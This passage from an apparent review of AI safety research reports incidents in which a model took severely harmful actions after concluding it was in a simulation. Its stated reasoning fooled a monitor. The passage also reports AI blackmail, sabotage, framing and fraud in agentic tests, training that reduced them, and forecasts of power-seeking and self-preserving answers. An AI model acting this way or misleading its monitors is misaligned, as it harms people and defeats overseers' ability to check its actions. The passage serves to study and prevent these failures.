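| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

This resembles self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. It also resembles the delusion described by Ortega and colleagues, in which a model treats its own choices as evidence about the world. Neither explanation is certain. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity weakly suggests that its stated belief was not entirely sincere. These models had already trained on their own rollouts with reinforcement learning, so a lack of such training is probably not the whole explanation.

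The premise that training and use involve the same situations fails more clearly. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right during training, but this assumption was wrong during the incidents. Anthropic found milder forms of biased reasoning in training, but these did not become more common as training went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

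An average over many prompts would have given little warning. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as the seven runs involved in the incidents, which makes the rate about one run in 69 million. But in a simulation designed to recreate the circumstances, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the behavior and because the models were correct when they concluded that the environment was simulated.

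The model's reasoning could also mislead a monitor. When one of Anthropic's monitors could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the claim that they were part of a simulation. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

### Safety training that did generalize

Training can also improve behavior in situations the training doesn't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it took the harmful option.

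| Additional training data | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good choices in similar dilemmas, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good choices with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Good choices with ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The expert never takes the harmful option in any of these datasets, so a bound that starts from the expert's rate of harm can't explain why some data worked so much better than others. The advice data were also the least similar to the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, as the rate was 19% without a final step in which a model rewrote them to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude.

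Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original problem to a gap in what the training covered. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models used ordinary chats, while in the test the model had tools and could act on its own. Adding descriptions of tools to the chats made training more effective, even though the model never needed the tools. In a separate experiment, a smaller model was trained on documents about Anthropic's principles and on high-quality answers, and the resulting improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning.

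Training on situations similar to the test was less dependable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on such dilemmas and almost never chose blackmail in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. A low rate of misbehavior on a test may therefore reflect only training on similar situations.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model when to stop. Anthropic created tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Partway through training, Mythos 5 averaged about 5.2 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Further training with a broader set of safety tasks, including ones like these, lowered the score to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training,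 partly because employees found the model more useful without them, but it now considers leaving them out a mistake.

These methods have not solved the wider problem. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

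Testing for a rare harm takes a very large sample if each test only records whether the harm occurred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each prompt by measuring the probability that the model will produce the harmful behavior, even if it doesn't do so in the test. A few prompts usually account for most of the risk, so they try to predict how likely the worst prompt in a larger sample is to produce the behavior.

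Let pₙ be the probability of harm that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

$$-\log\!\big(-\log p_n\big)=c+d\,\log n,$$

where c and d are constants fitted to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. If this holds, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log pₙ by the same factor. For example, suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The method then predicts a chance of about 0.2% for the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the most dangerous in 100,000.

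Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts for the most dangerous prompt were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. It also gave useful forecasts of how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

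Such tests can miss a failure because of the decoding method they use. Li and colleagues trained teachers to end lists early. The teachers made this error when sampled, but their greedy outputs remained correct. Greedy testing also missed the error in Qwen3 students that had inherited it. A forecast therefore has to use the same decoding method as the deployed model.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated to samples at most about a thousand times larger than their test samples, and they assumed that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Forecasts of this kind would not have predicted the incidents at Anthropic, because Anthropic's tests had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.
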